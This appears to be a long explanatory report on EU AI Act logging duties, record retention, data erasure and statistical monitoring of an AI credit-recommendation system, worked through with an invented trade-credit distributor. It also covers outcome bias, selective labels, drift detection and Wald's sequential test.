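These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date to 2 August 2028. The main reasons stated in the regulation are delays to technical standards and national authorities.

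The rules apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private firm that installs an unchanged older recruitment system in 2028 may therefore have no logging duty under the Act, even though it needs evidence as much as a firm that does.

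Most business recommendations, such as pricing furniture or ordering stock for a warehouse, fall outside the high-risk class. Assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons is high-risk, but the distributor sells to companies, so its system would normally fall outside the class. It should take legal advice if some of its customers are sole traders, because a sole trader is a natural person.

### The state of logging standards

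The Act does not specify a format for logs, and standards bodies are still working on one. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, describes ISO/IEC 24970:2026 as an international standard with requirements for logging events in AI systems. It lists the German version of the European edition as a final draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international text had just reached the final-draft stage. An older catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists 14 June 2027 as the planned European publication date. If the standard is published then, firms will have less than six months to apply it before the first high-risk duties begin.

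A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, is intended to directly support compliance with the Act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the standard covers, among other things, which events deployers need for monitoring. Smith reported that the draft had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it.

Sharif's format for AI agents is much further from being a standard. The IETF lists it as an individual draft that belongs to none of its publication streams. The latest revision, from August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and the IETF asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Competing proposals include AGTP-LOG and another IETF draft that would link an agent's instructions, permissions and actions across several systems.

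Sharif's draft also contains legal errors. The August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Firms can use the draft's hash chain, but they should check its compliance checklist against the Act before using it.

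### How long to keep records

Six months is ample for detecting most card fraud, but it is only half the wait for a new employee's first annual review. A firm that wants its records to be available when it needs them can derive the retention period *R* from the stages they have to cover:

*R* ≥ *d* + *t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>investigate</sub> + *t*<sub>claim</sub>

Here, *d* is the outcome delay. The other terms are the time the firm needs to notice a problem, the time it needs to investigate, and the time within which somebody can bring a claim.

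In the trade-credit example, the first results arrive in week 14 and the last in week 23. Suppose the distributor recognises only in week 23 that the model underestimated the risk, and then investigates for eight weeks. It needs the week 1 records for 13 + 9 + 8 = 30 weeks, four weeks longer than six months. If it deletes every record after 26 weeks, it will have lost the first 800 by the time the investigation ends, including all those from week 1. If the supplier replaced the model in week 2, the investigators could no longer compare the old model with the new one.

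The distributor may then want to claim damages from the credit agency. If it has three years from discovering the problem to do so, the total comes to about three years and seven months. Sharif's draft recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Twelve months would cover the distributor's investigation but not its claim.

Time limits for claims, and the dates they start from, vary by country and type of claim. If the limit runs from the original action, the firm should compare it with the sum of the other stages and use whichever is longer, rather than adding it to them. For example, under the July 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems such as those that providers build on their own general-purpose models, has five years to impose fines, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continues, from the day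 it ends.

The formula works less well when no result ever arrives, as with refused loan applicants. The best guide then is how long the applicant has to complain or sue. The firm should also estimate each stage from its slower cases, because using averages would mean deleting many records too soon. If a dispute starts, the firm has to suspend deletion of the relevant records until it ends.

### Personal data and erasure

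Keeping records for more than three years can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Recruitment records consist almost entirely of personal data. The distributor's records mostly concern companies, but they also name the credit manager and may include details about company directors.

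The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The retention formula gives the firm a specific reason for keeping a record and a date for deleting it, which is a much stronger justification than saying the record might be useful one day.

Hash chains make erasure harder, since deleting one record breaks the link to the next. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a *tombstone*, a stub that keeps the original identifier, time and hash but none of the contents. Software that checks the chain can then accept the gap. But a forger could remove an embarrassing record in the same way and claim that someone had asked for its erasure, so the firm needs separate evidence of the request.

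Alternatively, the firm can store personal data outside the chain and put only a hash of it in the decision record, so that it can delete the data without changing the chain. But people can guess the contents of some hashes. A century has fewer than 40,000 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to see which one matches. Abak warns that this kind of guessing works on predictable data, although Sharif's draft asserts that nobody can recover the content from its hashes. The firm can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the data before hashing, provided it keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the data.

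A firm can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and delete the key when it has to erase the data. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hashes still match, and any encrypted copies in old backups become unreadable. This fails if a copy of the key survives, or if somebody has exported the data to a spreadsheet or an email. The encryption might also be broken in future. A firm should check whether its data protection authority accepts the deletion of keys as erasure before relying on this method.

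With both methods, auditors can no longer find out what information the system used once the firm has deleted the data or the key. The firm can reduce this loss by keeping the model version, the predicted risk and the result in a form that no longer identifies anyone. It could then still measure how often the model was wrong, but couldn't determine why it was wrong about a particular person.

### Whether full records increase legal risk

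A firm's lawyers may object to keeping such detailed records, because in many countries an opponent in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents. A record showing that the credit manager spent an average of 3.6 seconds on each customer would help the opponent, and the firm would have no such record to hand over if it had never logged the time.

The objection has some force, because a firm that makes a careless decision and documents it thoroughly could lose a case it might otherwise have won. But some evidence usually exists even if the firm keeps no records. The customer has the email about the new limit, the accounts system contains the change, and the supplier may have logs of its own. The firm would have to respond to other people's evidence without any of its own.

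Full records can also protect the firm. The entry for customer 0583, for instance, would help show that the credit manager did not ignore the late payments, and would support a claim against the agency. Deleting records after a dispute has begun is especially risky, because courts in some countries may assume the contents were unfavourable to the firm. The AI Office can order the operators it supervises to retain data, and can fine those that disobey.

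The firm can limit its legal exposure and still keep the evidence. It can delete records on schedule when the retention period ends and ask staff to enter facts and reasons instead of speculation about who was at fault. It can also fix the problems the records reveal. If the distributor would not want a court to see how quickly its credit manager approved a list, it can give her more time or a shorter list the following week.

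## When later evidence shows that a recommendation was wrong

In week 14, the distributor gets its first results. Its AI system predicted that about four of the first 200 customers would default, but 11 have. The distributor expected to earn €30,000 on this group and has lost €40,000 instead. Its managing director concludes that the system was wrong.

He may be right, but a bad result is only one kind of contradicting evidence, and it is often weak on its own. The distributor has to work out what kind of evidence it has and how strong it is before deciding what to do about the other 1,800 customers.

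### Five kinds of contradiction

Later evidence can count against a recommendation in five ways, and each casts doubt on a different group of the system's other recommendations.

| Kind of contradiction | Invented example | Other recommendations to check |
|---|---|---|
| An input was false at the time | An agency reported that a customer paid on time when it was already paying late | All that used the same input or source |
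| The result fell outside the prediction | 11 of 200 customers defaulted instead of about four | All for similar cases, until the firm knows the cause |
| Conditions changed afterwards | A large builder collapsed in March and stopped paying its roofers | Those the firm has not yet acted on, and those whose actions are still running |
| The model had a fault | The scoring model treated missing payment data as "paid on time" | All from the same version that the fault could have affected |
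| The recommendation broke a rule | The system proposed a €60,000 limit when company policy allowed €50,000 | All to which the rule applied |

If an input was false, the firm learns little about the model from the wrong recommendation, because the model may have drawn the right conclusion from the wrong data. The error may affect only one file or everything an agency has supplied. The firm can use the two dates it stored for each fact to tell whether the input was false at the time or the fact changed later.

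A result outside the predicted range, such as sales of 250 chairs against a forecast of 400 to 500, is the least specific of the five kinds of evidence. A false input, a model fault, a change in conditions or chance could have caused it.

If conditions changed after the decision, the original recommendation may have been sound, but the firm shouldn't act on similar ones that still assume the old conditions. Suppliers of AI systems can overuse changed conditions as an excuse. A model meant to work through ordinary ups and downs has to allow for a mild downturn.

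A model fault affects decisions with good results as well as those with bad ones. If the firm saved the inputs, it can run them through a corrected version of the model to see which recommendations change. A recommendation that broke a rule was wrong whatever the result. For example, a credit limit that the rules forbade is still forbidden if the customer pays on time. This applies only if the rule was in force on the date of the decision, and a rule introduced later counts as a change in conditions.

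### From a bad result to a wrong recommendation

The managing director's argument needs two premises that he has left out. In full, it runs:

1. The result was bad.
2. Another option would have turned out better.
3. A sound recommendation never picks an option that turns out worse than another.
4. So the recommendation was unsound.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first premise is usually the easiest to check, although even an apparent default can turn out to be a bookkeeping error. The second premise is plausible for a customer who defaults, since the distributor would have kept its €10,000. It is much less certain for a shop that cut its prices and made a loss, because the shop might have lost more on unsold stock if it had kept its prices the same.

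The third premise is false whenever someone has to decide under uncertainty. At a 2% risk of default, the distributor expects to gain €150 on each increase (€350 minus 2% of €10,000), even though it knows that some customers will default. The premise would hold only if the system knew in advance which ones. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, similarly observe that an outcome alone can't be used to improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant.

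Results can still count indirectly. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result makes it more likely that there were warnings. A good decision record largely removes this reason for relying on the result. A firm can also use repeated results to learn the odds in similar cases.

### Experiments on outcome bias

People give results too much weight when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey called this tendency outcome bias and demonstrated it in five experiments that gave participants the relevant information the decision maker had.

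In Baron and Hershey's first study, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students gave the doctor's decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no, though all seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

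The second experiment, with 41 participants, found the same bias. It also tested whether outcomes draw people's attention to the arguments that fit them. It found evidence of this when a doctor had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test.

The third experiment is the most similar to a business decision. Forty participants rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off, so the result of the option he rejected also affected their ratings.

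In the fourth experiment, 29 participants also rated the doctor's general competence. The bias extended to these ratings, even after Baron and Hershey excluded those from anyone who thought results should matter.

In the fifth experiment, 111 students read about another student who had drawn once from a "mystery" deck of cards and once from an ordinary one, winning $20 for each red card. Each participant saw only one result. After seeing two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. After seeing two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had made the better choices, since it makes sense to leave the mystery deck after a black card but not after a red one.

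In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Even the 44 participants who said results should not count rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher than failed ones.

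The replication used a single medical case, and neither study tested recommendations from AI. No group gave ratings without seeing a result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. But the bias also appears outside questionnaires. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative.

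Baron and Hershey warn that understanding the confusion isn't enough to eliminate it, so a firm can hide the results from its reviewers. The distributor could take the January records of ten customers who defaulted and ten who paid, remove everything added later, and ask someone outside the credit department to judge the 20 recommendations.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a tile merchant defaults because its warehouse burned down. All the inputs were accurate, and the model put the risk at 1.6%. The recommendation was sound, with an expected gain of €190, and the loss was bad luck. The distributor should still count this default when it compares predicted and actual defaults for the whole group. If it excluded every default that it could attribute to bad luck, almost any model would look accurate.

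Customer 0583, the roofing company with the false agency report, is the opposite case. Suppose it pays in full and the distributor earns its €350. The agency's correction is still evidence against the recommendation. The distributor can rerun the scoring model with the correct report to find out how much the error mattered. If the risk comes out at 6%, the expected result was a loss of €250, and the distributor made money on a limit it should not have raised. If it comes out at 1.9%, the error was harmless in this case. Either way, the agency may have made the same mistake about other customers, and the distributor would not discover this if it investigated only its losses.

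In the third case, the firm's own action makes a forecast false. Suppose the system predicts a 30% risk that a customer will default, so the credit manager phones and agrees on weekly instalments, and the customer pays. The forecast now looks too pessimistic, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the call. The firm's action can also make a forecast come true, for example if the distributor cuts a struggling customer's credit and the customer fails because it can't buy stock.

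Researchers call forecasts that influence what they predict *performative*. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) write *D*(*θ*) for the population that results when a firm uses a model with settings *θ*. The model that fits the old data best may fit *D*(*θ*) badly, because customers or their circumstances have changed in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues had earlier found that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, mainly that the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model.

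The distributor's programme may have a mild version of this problem. A customer with €10,000 more credit can run up more debt, and may default because of it. If the supplier trained the model on customers whose limits stayed the same, the model's 2% prediction is for a customer who doesn't get the increase. The decision record should therefore state which action a prediction assumes, as in "default within 13 weeks if we raise the limit". The firm can test a prediction that assumes no increase only on customers whose limits it didn't raise.

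### Eleven defaults instead of four

If each of the first 200 customers defaults independently with a probability of 2%, the number of defaults *X* follows the binomial distribution:

*P*(*X* ≥ 11) = 1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>10</sup> C(200, *k*) × 0.02<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.98<sup>200−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.0025

C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* customers out of 200. Chance alone would produce 11 or more defaults in about one in 400 such groups.

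This 0.25% is the probability of at least 11 defaults if the prediction is right, not the probability that the prediction is right. To estimate that second probability, the distributor needs an alternative default rate and a view of how plausible each rate was before the defaults occurred. Exactly 11 defaults are about 67 times as likely at a true rate of 5% as at 2%. If the distributor had given the 5% rate a one-in-twenty chance and the 2% rate the rest, it should now give the 5% rate a probability of about 78%.

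The first group lost money, but that doesn't prove that the whole programme will. The observed rate is 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 9.6%, which includes the break-even rate of 3.5%.

| Assumption | Chance of 11 or more defaults among 200 |
|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 0.25% |
| 3.5%, independent | 9.5% |
| 5%, independent | 42% |
| 2% on average, but 1.5% in nine terms out of ten and 6.5% in the tenth | 7.6% |

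The last row no longer assumes that customers default independently. Roofers, tilers and plumbers often work for the same builders, so a downturn can hit many of them at once. In this row's invented figures, the long-run rate is still 2%, but one term in ten falls in a downturn. Eleven or more defaults are then about 30 times as likely as in the first row, and nearly all of that probability comes from the downturn terms. Such a result could easily occur in a bad quarter even if the model is accurate on average.

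Clustering also weakens later evidence. The groups from weeks 2 to 10 will be exposed to much of the same downturn, so ten bad groups would not be ten independent pieces of evidence against the model.

The 11 defaults are therefore strong evidence against an independent 2% risk for each customer in this term. They don't show whether the cause was a downturn, false data or a faulty model. The distributor can check for a downturn by looking at defaults among customers outside the programme, and for false data by looking at the agency's later corrections. It should also check which version of the model scored the first 200 customers. If the supplier replaced that version in week 2, the defaults are weaker evidence about the other 1,800. If the distributor repeats the calculation every week, its overall chance of a false alarm will be higher than 0.25%, which matters when it sets its triggers.

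### The results nobody sees

All 11 defaults come from customers who received more credit. Suppose the system also advised against an increase for 1,000 other customers, and the distributor followed this advice. As with refused loan applicants, nobody will learn whether these customers would have paid if given more credit.

The *selective-labels problem* arises when a firm's own decisions determine which cases get a result, or label. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Estimates of a test's accuracy can be misleading if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients selected for further examination.

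*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between results that exist but are hidden and results that never occur. For example, an insurer can still uncover fraud in a claim that nobody checked. But if a bank never made a loan, it can only estimate from other customers whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Default rates among accepted applicants can be much lower than among applicants in general. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of these went bad. In a simulation by the same researchers, bad loans seemed to make up only 1.4% of those a model accepted when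 it was tested on previously accepted customers. The figure was about 21% on a representative sample of applicants.

Retraining a model only on accepted customers can make its recommendations worse. In an extreme example from Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a feature that puts their score below the threshold. The lender accepts only the remaining tenth, who all repay. A model retrained on these results relies on the feature as heavily as its settings allow, while one trained on everyone's results would ignore it.

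### Holdouts, exceptions and the former method

A firm can obtain some of the missing results by deciding a few cases at random. One way is to keep a *holdout group* of randomly chosen customers, for whom it changes nothing even though the system recommends acting. The distributor could keep 200 of its 2,000 customers on their old limits from week 1, which would give up €30,000 a term in expected gains. In week 14, it could compare them with the first 200 customers whose limits it raised, provided it had also chosen those customers at random.

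If ten of the holdouts had also defaulted, the extra credit would explain little, and the distributor could focus on whether there was a downturn or the model had misjudged the whole group. If only three had, the extra credit might have caused some of the defaults. But even if the credit made no difference, a gap of 11 to three, or a larger one in the same direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

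With *random exceptions*, the firm acts in a few cases, chosen at random, where the system advises against it. Suppose the distributor raises the limits of 100 of the 1,000 customers the system turned down. If 8% of them default, it loses €80,000 and earns €35,000 in margin, so the evidence costs €45,000. If only 2% default, it gains €15,000 and learns that the system has been rejecting good customers. Smaller increases would limit the cost, but customers might handle €2,000 of extra credit differently from €10,000.

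To get its evidence, Monedo approved some applicants at random, which led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. A South African lender kept the risk lower by leaving out the worst cases. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how the lender's loan officers divided rejected applicants into 705 they considered clearly unfit and 787 they considered marginal. Software then picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random and displayed a message to approve them. The resulting loans appear to have been much less profitable than the lender's ordinary loans, but still profitable, which suggests that the lender had been too strict.

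Only 53% of the 325 received a loan, because the officers' pay depended partly on repayment and they were reluctant to take risks. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the software had picked with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan. Counting only the people the officers approved would have brought the officers' judgement back into the sample. A firm that tries this should expect similar resistance from staff whose bonuses depend on results.

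Running the *former method* alongside the new one adds no credit risk, but somebody has to maintain the old rule and its data. The useful cases are those where the two methods disagree. If the old rule would have refused eight of the 11 customers who defaulted and few of the 189 who paid, the new model probably missed something. If the old rule would have approved nearly all of them, a downturn becomes a more likely explanation for the defaults. The comparison can't settle cases that the old rule would have approved and the new system refused, because the firm never gave those customers credit and can't see whether they would have paid.

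A firm that can't afford experiments can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned simulated results to rejected applicants, using assumed default probabilities, and averaged the resulting estimates. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in estimating the share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. But they could measure that improvement only because Monedo had paid for a random sample.

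### When the later evidence is itself wrong

Evidence that arrives after a decision can be as unreliable as the inputs to it. Suppose two of the 11 customers in default are withholding payment because the distributor sent them damaged tiles. That leaves nine defaults, and the probability of seeing that many if the 2% prediction was correct is about 1 in 50, up from 1 in 400 with 11 defaults.

Evidence that another AI system produces needs particular care. The distributor might use a language model to identify customers in financial trouble from their emails, and then compare their default rate with that of other customers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of labelling errors on the measured gap. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − *FDR* − *FOR*), where *FDR* is the share of wrong labels among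 customers marked as in trouble and *FOR* is the share among the rest. With an *FDR* of 10% and an *FOR* of 5%, a true gap of 6 percentage points would be measured as 5.1. If the errors are related to the outcome, for instance because the model misses the customers who hide their problems best, the formula has further terms and the measured gap can be too large or too small.

A firm can grade each piece of later evidence before acting on it:

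- *Unverified* evidence comes from a single source that nobody has checked, such as a rumour or an automatic label.
- *Provisional* evidence comes from a source with direct knowledge but may still change, such as an overdue payment or a corrected agency report.
- *Confirmed* evidence is final, or has the support of a second, independent source. Two agencies that buy their data from the same supplier count as one source.

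The agency's correction on customer 0583 is provisional, because the agency has already been wrong once and may be wrong again. The distributor could confirm the correction by calling one of the roofing company's other suppliers, but checking takes time, and the distributor raises 200 credit limits a week. It can reasonably postpone an increase on provisional evidence, because a short delay does little harm. It should confirm the evidence before taking credit away from a customer, and that decision also depends on what the customer has already done with the money.

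The firm should keep the grades attached when it adds up its results. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predictions about neurological recovery, evaluates patients whose outcomes are certain separately from those for whom it has only experts' guesses. The credit manager can likewise report nine confirmed defaults and two disputed ones, with the probability for each total, so that the managing director can see how much the result depends on the damaged tiles.

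## Which signals should trigger a fallback

When the 11 defaults came to light in week 14, the distributor had already raised all 2,000 limits. A firm that waits for results may have nothing left to stop, so it has to respond to earlier evidence, which is usually weaker. It can decide in advance how much evidence is enough by setting triggers, which are conditions that oblige it to restrict or stop its reliance on the AI system. When a trigger fires, the firm switches to a fallback, which is another way of making the decisions, such as an older rule or human judgement.

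### Six kinds of signal

| Signal | When it arrives | Invented example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or stale inputs | Minutes | The credit agency's data feed stopped nine days ago | The system is working from missing or old data |
| Shift in inputs | Hours to days | Roofers rise from 8% to 25% of the customers on the list | The cases differ from earlier ones |
| Shift in recommendations | Hours to days | The system recommends increases for 90% of customers, up from 60% | The cases or the system have changed |
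| Overrides and complaints | Days to weeks | The credit manager rejects 12 increases in a week instead of two | People have noticed something they disagree with |
| Early proxies of the result | Weeks | More customers than usual are two weeks late with an invoice | Bad results have become more likely |
| The result | Week 14 onwards | 11 of 200 customers have defaulted | The prediction was too low for this group, unless chance explains the gap |

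Early signals are usually weak, but broken inputs are the exception. A firm can tell that a data feed has stopped without using statistics, so it can let software block recommendations whenever a required input is missing or too old. These checks don't catch false data, such as the agency's mistaken report on customer 0583, which was complete and only eight days old when the distributor acted on it.

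Firms often measure shifts in inputs and recommendations with the population stability index (PSI). It compares each category's share of recent cases, *a<sub>i</sub>*, with its share in a reference period, *e<sub>i</sub>*:

PSI = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *e<sub>i</sub>*) × ln(*a<sub>i</sub>*/*e<sub>i</sub>*)

Suppose half of the distributor's customers used to have a predicted default risk below 1.5%, 30% had a risk between 1.5% and 2.5%, and 20% had a risk above 2.5%. If this week's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI is 0.24. Financial firms commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

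Overrides and complaints come from people who may have information the system lacks, but seasonal patterns and staffing changes can also affect them, according to the same paper. A low override rate is reassuring only if reviewers look at the cases, which the distributor's credit manager did not do. Complaints are also one-sided, because customers may complain about too little credit but hardly any complain about too much.

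An early proxy is a signal that tends to accompany a result but that the firm can observe sooner, such as a late invoice before a default. Some proxies come from another AI system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a method by Coombs and colleagues for monitoring AI that reads medical scans. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiology report, and clinical staff investigate when that diagnosis differs from the scan-reading AI's prediction. The review warns that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong too.

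Even results can mislead while they are still coming in. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, late results only delay an estimate if the delay doesn't depend on the model's decisions or the results themselves. In trade credit, the delay depends on the result. A customer can go bankrupt in the third week of its term, but the distributor can't confirm that a customer has avoided default until the term ends. If the distributor counted results as they arrived, its early results would all be defaults. It should wait until the term has ended for a whole group of customers, or compare the defaults so far with the number it normally sees by that point.

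### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

A shift in the inputs doesn't always make a model less accurate, and a model can become less accurate without one. The overall default rate depends on the mix of customers and on the risk that each type of customer carries:

*P*(default) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) × *P*(default | *x*)

Here, *x* is a type of customer as described by the model's inputs, such as a roofer who pays four days late on average. Input monitoring can detect only changes in *P*(*x*), the mix of customers. The model's predictions go wrong when *P*(default | *x*), the probability that a customer of that type defaults, no longer matches what the model learned.

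If the distributor opens a branch in a region with many tilers, the customer mix changes and the PSI may exceed 0.2, but nothing is wrong if tilers default as often as the model predicts. Suppose instead that builders start paying their roofers late, and the roofers' risk rises from 2% to 5%. The roofers keep paying the distributor on time until their cash runs out, so their files look the same as before and the PSI stays at zero.

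*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* shows both situations on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The study trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and followed it over five later periods, using monitors that worked without knowing which transactions were actually fraudulent. When random noise was added to three inputs, the monitors reacted in all five periods. But in the first period the noise barely changed the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

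In another scenario, the study left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraud as legitimate. The F1 score fell to 0.008, but the monitors didn't react in any period. They couldn't detect the change because they used only the model's inputs and outputs, which had stayed the same. The experiment illustrates this limit but doesn't measure how often such hidden changes occur. The model was also weak from the start, with an F1 score of 0.133.

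*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts whether technology workers seek mental-health treatment. The model relies heavily on whether workers say a condition interferes with their work. In simulated data, the researchers gradually halved the strength of the link between this answer and treatment. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of three kinds of input monitoring gave a reliable alarm.

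Newer methods try to ignore harmless shifts in the data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor, D3M, that looks for disagreement between models instead of reacting to every change. Its guarantees depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs. *WATCH* (2025) presents a method that adapts to mild input shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones. But when the inputs look the same as before, a firm needs true results to discover the harm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), another literature review, likewise finds that tracking a model's errors detects a drop in performance directly but requires true results, while tracking the data doesn't require them but may flag shifts that don't matter.

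A shift in the inputs is a good reason to examine a sample of cases, but it is seldom enough to justify stopping the system. The results still need to be checked when the inputs have not shifted.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

The calculation for the 11 defaults covered a single test of one group, but a firm monitoring a system tests again every week. Suppose the distributor tests each new group of 200 customers separately and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. Over ten groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%.

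Repeatedly testing a running total makes false alarms more likely, because the total drifts up and down by chance and frequent checks are more likely to catch it at an extreme. With a standard test that has a 5% false alarm rate for a single look, ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data produce a false alarm in about 19% of cases, and a firm that kept testing forever would be certain to get one.

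Watching many measures at once has a similar effect. Lafrance and colleagues monitored 22 inputs at 21 points in their simulation. At 14 of these points, at least one input exceeded the alarm level, although the simulation had not shifted any of them.

### A sequential test in full

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows for repeated looks. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two possible default rates and keeps a running score of which one fits the results better. The distributor would use it as follows:

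1. Choose the two rates. The prediction is 2%. The alternative is 5%, at which each increase loses €150 on average, so the distributor would want to stop.
2. Choose the error rates. The distributor accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm (*α*) if the true rate is 2%, and a 10% chance of missing the problem (*β*) if it is 5%.
3. Calculate the thresholds. The upper one is ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) = ln 90 = 4.50. The lower one is ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)) = −2.29.
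4. Start the score at zero. Each default adds ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.9163. Each customer who doesn't default changes it by ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.0311.
5. Update the score every week. At 4.50 or above, stop the programme. At −2.29 or below, accept the 2% prediction and end the test. In between, wait for more results.

| Week | Customers whose term has ended | Defaults | Change in score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
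| 14 | 200 from week 1 | 11 | 11 × 0.9163 − 189 × 0.0311 = 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 15 | 200 from week 2 | 9 | 9 × 0.9163 − 191 × 0.0311 = 2.31 | 6.51 |

The alarm doesn't sound in week 14, because 4.20 is just below 4.50. It sounds in week 15.

The score is the logarithm of how many times as likely the results are at a 5% rate as at 2%. In week 14 this ratio is 67, and the distributor requires 90. If the true rate is 2%, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's money stays at €1 on average, so the chance of it ever reaching €90 is at most one in 90. Requiring a ratio of 90 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to about 1.1%, however often the distributor checks the results.

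The alarm does not go off in week 14, even though chance alone would produce 11 or more defaults in only 0.25% of such groups. That figure applies to a single look. The sequential test requires stronger evidence from any one group because the distributor looks every week.

If the distributor updated the score after every customer, the test would need results from about 235 customers on average at a true rate of 5%, and about 183 at 2%. A test with a fixed number of customers and the same error rates would need more than 400.

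The 1% false-alarm rate assumes that customers default independently. If 6.5% of them default in a downturn, the alarm will usually sound even if the long-run rate is 2%. The distributor may want to stop the increases anyway, since each one loses €300 on average at a 6.5% default rate. The test can also end too soon. A group with exactly four defaults scores −2.43, which would end the test in favour of the prediction, although the model could get worse a month later. The distributor can restart the score at zero, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

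Recent research extends the gambling comparison to cases where the firm can't specify two rates in advance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a betting-based test that controls false alarms even when conditions change repeatedly and unpredictably. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI's text inputs and outputs. Its monitors continually update their estimate of what kind of shift is under way. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, they detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed estimate and the same false-alarm level. As few as 30 reference examples were enough to keep false alarms under control.

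### How many actions come before the alarm

A firm's exposure is the number of actions it takes before the alarm sounds. With *r* actions a week and *t* weeks until the alarm, it is *r* × *t*. The wait consists of the outcome delay *d* and the extra weeks the test needs if one weekly group is not enough. If it needs *g* groups:

Exposure = *r* × *t* = *r* × (*d* + *g* − 1)

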